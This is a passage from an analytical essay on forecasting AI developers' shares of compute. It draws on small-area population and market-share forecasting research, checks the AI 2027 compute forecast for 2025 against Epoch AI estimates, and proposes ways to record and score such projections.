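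Tests in other countries have had more mixed results. In *New Evaluations of Simple Models for Small Area Population Forecasts* (2014), Tom Wilson tested 10 single models, 627 averages of them and 200,000 rules for choosing between them. He compared their forecasts for 2011 with the outcomes in areas of Australia, New Zealand, and England and Wales. The best single models were constant-share and a version of share-of-growth that sets negative shares of growth to zero. Only a small proportion of the averages and rules beat them. With so many combinations, some will do better by luck, and an analyst can't tell in advance which ones.

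Constant-share did much better there than in Rayer's test. It also had the lowest errors in a Greek study by Xanthos and others that Wilson and colleagues describe. The results may differ because those two tests covered only ten years. Rayer's constant-share projections were 16 percent too high on average after 20 years, which suggests that the typical US county was steadily losing share to a few that grew quickly.

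The best averages in Wilson's study mostly combined constant-share with some form of share-of-growth, which amounts to averaging the national and local trends. For AI compute, those two methods give nearly the same shares, so it is better to average constant-share with separate-growth. Constant-share puts Anthropic's share of the five developers' compute in 2030 at 19 percent and separate-growth puts it at 56 percent, for an average of 38 percent. Averaging all four methods gives 35 percent.

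More elaborate methods have seldom done much better than simple ones. For ten states, Rayer compared averages of his simple methods with official population projections that modelled births, deaths and migration separately. Over about five years, the simple averages missed by 3.4 percent and the official projections by 3.5 percent. In *Forecasting by Extrapolation*, Armstrong (1984) reviewed 25 years of research, reached a similar conclusion, and recommended simple methods and combined forecasts.

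Newer techniques may have a slight advantage. Wilson, Grossman and Temple, in *Evaluation of the best M4 competition methods for small area population forecasting*, applied the ten best entries from an international forecasting contest to about 4,000 small areas. The entries did relatively well against two simple benchmarks and improved on them significantly for particular forecasts. The winning entry, which is partly a neural network, needed a workaround to forecast ten years ahead because 15 years of data were too few, and nobody has even that much data on AI developers.

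### Brands and their rivals

Marketing researchers have asked whether models that use prices and advertising to explain market shares predict those shares better than assuming no change. In 1984, Brodie and de Kluyver compared attraction models with linear and multiplicative ones. Brodie, Ghosh and Leeflang (1985) discuss this test and two others like it from 1984. In a later review, Cooper found that attraction models had at most a marginal advantage.

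In 1987 Brodie and de Kluyver reported that naive forecasts often beat econometric models of market share for 15 brands in three markets. The explanation in *Predictive accuracy of simple versus complex econometric market share models* (1992) is that a model with many parameters and few data points fits the noise in the data, which a naive forecast avoids because it has no parameters to estimate.

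Explanatory models beat naive ones once the data improved. *A comparative study of market share models using disaggregate data* used weekly records from shop scanners, which give far more observations. It found that attraction models predicted best overall, but linear models did better when important variables were missing.

But these tests generally gave the models the rivals' actual prices and promotions, which a real forecaster has to guess. Bonfrer and Brodie (1994), in *Conditions When Market Share Models Are Useful for Forecasting*, confirmed the advantage but found that it shrank considerably when they also had to forecast competitors' actions. *Forecasting performance of market share models* (1994), which used data on crackers, baking chips, nappies and toilet tissue, found that attraction models still did best when competitors' actions had to be predicted. However, naive forecasts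 beat every model when the errors in those predictions were large.

Armstrong and Brodie (1999) conclude in *Forecasting for Marketing* that a no-change forecast is usually enough for a market in rough equilibrium. Explanatory models do best when the causes are strong and about to change a lot, past data are ample, and the forecaster can predict or control the causes. The AI market is far from equilibrium, and revenue and funding clearly affect how much compute developers can get. But the data are scarce, and predicting OpenAI's revenue is about as hard as predicting its compute, so an analyst has no good reason to put much trust in either kind of forecast.

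### What carries over to AI

Projections for AI developers will probably err in the same directions as those for counties. Separate growth is likely to project too large a share for the fastest-growing developer, and shift-share too small a share for a developer that has been losing share. Measurement error makes this more likely for AI developers than for counties. A census counts people fairly accurately, whereas the top of Epoch AI's interval for Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 is twice the bottom. The developer that seems to have grown fastest is often one whose latest figure is too high, in which case its growth will seem to slow when better data arrive.

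But growth may slow less among AI developers than among counties, because fast-growing counties run short of land and housing, while developers can use their growing revenue to buy more chips.

The size of the errors in county projections does not carry over to AI projections. A county growing by 30 percent a decade becomes 1.7 times as large in 20 years, while the world's AI compute grows by that much in about six months. Rayer averaged over thousands of counties and several decades, while an AI forecast covers a handful of companies with one to three years of data. The 40 percent rule would give Anthropic about 30 percent of the group's compute in 2030, but it can't be applied with any confidence because it comes from base periods as long as the projection horizon, and the base period here is only a fifth as long.

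For OpenAI and Anthropic a small test is possible. Suppose an analyst at the start of 2025 had known both companies' compute at the end of 2023 and 2024, using the rough figure of 42,000 H100e for Anthropic in 2023. For Anthropic's share of the pair at the end of 2025, the four methods would have given:

- 35 percent with constant-share
- 37 percent with share-of-growth, using the pair's actual total for 2025
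- 41 percent with shift-share
- 42 percent with separate growth

The later estimate is 41 percent, so extending the trend worked better than holding the share constant. But given the interval for Anthropic's 2025 compute, its true share could be anywhere from 33 to 50 percent. All four projections fall within that range, so even this result can't establish which method was best.

### AI 2027's forecast for 2025

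In April 2025 Dean forecast that the world would have 18 million H100e at the end of the year. Epoch AI estimates that vendors had sold about 20 million by then, which makes the forecast 10 percent too low. If chips start operating one quarter after they are sold, 16 million were operating at the end of the year and the forecast was 12 percent too high. With a two-quarter lag, it was 50 percent too high.

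Dean started from a stock of 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 and expected it to grow 2.1-fold in 2025. Epoch AI's estimate that the stock tripled that year implies that it began the year at about 6.7 million. Dean's starting point was therefore about a quarter too high and his growth rate much too low. These errors partly cancelled, leaving a smaller error in his forecast of the total.

He expected the leading developer to have 9 percent of the world's compute, or about 1.6 million H100e, between July 2025 and February 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 was 1.74 million, close to the projected amount. OpenAI's share was also close to the projection, at 8.7 percent of chips sold or 10.9 percent of operating chips, unless the lag between sale and operation was two quarters.

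The forecast for xAI was much worse. Dean expected it to add 1.3 million H100e in 2025, but it added about 412,000 and was using 615,000 in all at the end of the year. A further cluster of 278,000 was running by April 2026, but counting all of it in 2025 would still give only about half of the forecast gain. For Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, Dean had estimated what fraction of announced spending would go to AI servers. For xAI, he took the full amount of an announced figure of about $30 billion for AI servers and divided it by an assumed price per chip. This treated the company's own target as a purchase, which is a likely cause of the error.

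Dean expected Google to add 2.2 million H100e and Meta 1.6 million. Epoch AI's ownership data show gains of 3.6 million and 1.5 million. But these outcomes are themselves estimates, and revisions to them can be larger than the forecast error. Epoch AI revised its TPU estimates upwards in January 2026. Without that revision, Google would have had about 4.0 million H100e at the end of 2025 instead of 5.0 million, the same total that Dean's numbers imply.

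Any forecast should be compared with a simple alternative, such as no change. The next table does this for four of the shares, given as percentages of all chips sold. The 2025 forecasts for xAI, Google and Meta are the starting amounts plus the expected gains.

| | Start, end of 2024 | Forecast, end of 2025 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, compute used | 5% | 9% | 8.7% |
| xAI, compute used | 2% | 8.3% | 3.1% |
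| Google, chips owned | 21% | 22.1% | 24.9% |
| Meta, chips owned | 13% | 15.0% | 11.6% |

The forecasts missed by an average of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for leaving every share at its starting value. With four cases, the difference means little. The forecast correctly predicted that OpenAI's share would nearly double, which the averages don't show.

The main forecast is for the end of 2027 and still has a year to run. One can check whether the developers are on course by drawing a path along which each share grows by the same factor every year from its 2024 value to its 2027 value. (This path is not in Dean's forecast. The 2027 share for xAI is the 9 percent that he gives for chips owned.)

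| Developer | Dean, 2024 | Dean, 2027 | Steady path, 2025 | Estimate, chips sold | Estimate, operating chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% | 7.9% | 8.7% | 10.9% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% | 5.6% | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 6% | 16% | 8.3% | 7.9% | 9.9% |
| Meta's AI lab | 4% | 6% | 4.6% | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| xAI | 2% | 9% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 3.8% |

All five developers were within a percentage point of the forecast path when measured by chips sold, and ahead of it when measured by operating chips with a one-quarter lag. Even xAI was roughly on course for 2027, because the forecast had placed so much of xAI's growth in 2025. This is good early evidence for the forecast, but it covers only the first of three years, when the projected shares had the least time to diverge from the actual ones. SpaceX has since rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, which moves both developers off the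 path in opposite directions.

Epoch AI projected that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI in revenue by mid-2026, and the timing was right. But "could overtake" would also have been true if Anthropic had stayed behind, so the projection deserves less credit than one with a probability.

### Recording a projection so that it can be scored

Wilson and colleagues reviewed 84 papers on small-area forecasting but reported few error figures, because the studies used different error measures and horizons and often gave no overall error. People who forecast AI developers' shares can avoid this problem by deciding how to score a projection before its date arrives. The table shows an example for the five developers, using the average of four methods.

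| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Compute used for research, training and inference, in H100e |
| Denominator | The five developers' combined compute |
| Target date | 31 December 2026 |
| Data | Epoch AI's September 2026 release, for the end of 2024 and 2025 |
| Method | Average of constant-share, share-of-growth, shift-share and separate-growth |
| Shares | OpenAI 29%, Google DeepMind 24%, Anthropic 23%, Meta 16%, SpaceXAI 8% |
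| 90% range for Anthropic | 14% to 35% |
| Probability that Anthropic has more than OpenAI | 27% |
| Conditions | Group total triples; no adjustment for leases signed in 2026 |
| Alternative to beat | Every share stays at its end-2025 value |
| Outcome | First Epoch AI release that covers the date, checked again a year later |

The range and the probability account only for measurement error and ordinary yearly changes in growth. An analyst making a forecast rather than a mechanical projection would raise Anthropic's share and chance of leading because of the SpaceX lease and outside forecasts of its power capacity.

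A record of projected shares has to specify whether each share is for a named company or for whichever company leads. Dean projected that the leading developer would earn $45 billion in 2026, and assumed that this would be OpenAI. His forecast was too high for OpenAI, which will earn about $35 billion at its late-November run rate, but too low for the actual leader, Anthropic, which will pass $50 billion if its fourth quarter equals its third.

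A projection should give shares directly rather than leave readers to calculate them from forecast amounts. Fok found that dividing a forecast of a brand's sales by a forecast of its category's total sales gives a biased forecast of the brand's share.

A simple score for a set of shares is half the sum of the absolute errors,

½ × Σ |forecast share − actual share|

which is the fraction of the total that the forecast gave to the wrong developer. A constant-share projection from the end of 2024 would have misplaced 7.3 percent of the five developers' compute a year later. That gives future one-year forecasts a rough number to beat.

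Errors in small shares barely affect this score. Projecting 4 percent for a developer that ends up with 2 adds only a point, though the projection is twice the outcome. Percentage errors have a different flaw: a projection can be too high by any amount but never more than 100 percent too low. Armstrong and Brodie recommend taking logarithms of the forecast and the outcome, which counts a forecast of twice the outcome as the same size of error as a forecast of half the outcome.

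A standard score for a 90 percent range is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower is better. The range for Anthropic in the example is 21 points wide, so it scores 21 if the outcome is inside. If Anthropic's share is 40 percent, 5 points above the top, the score is 21 + 20 × 5 = 121. The penalty discourages ranges that are too narrow, which is the usual fault. Armstrong and Brodie report that far more than 5 percent of outcomes have fallen outside 95 percent ranges, and sometimes more than half. The spread between several forecasts is not a safe range either. In one study they cite, the outcome fell outside the range of 22 economists' forecasts about 43 percent of the time.

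For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The 27 percent forecast in the example scores 0.07 if OpenAI still has more compute and 0.53 if Anthropic does. A 50 percent forecast scores 0.25 either way.

One year's results can't show whether a forecaster's probabilities are reliable. The five shares must add to 100 percent, so they are not five separate tests. Forecasting every quarter, for chips owned and revenue as well as compute used, would build a record faster. Weather forecasters learn the outcome every day, and when they give a 60 percent chance of rain, it rains about 60 percent of the time. Where feedback is slow, Armstrong and Brodie suggest writing down beforehand all the reasons the forecast might be wrong.
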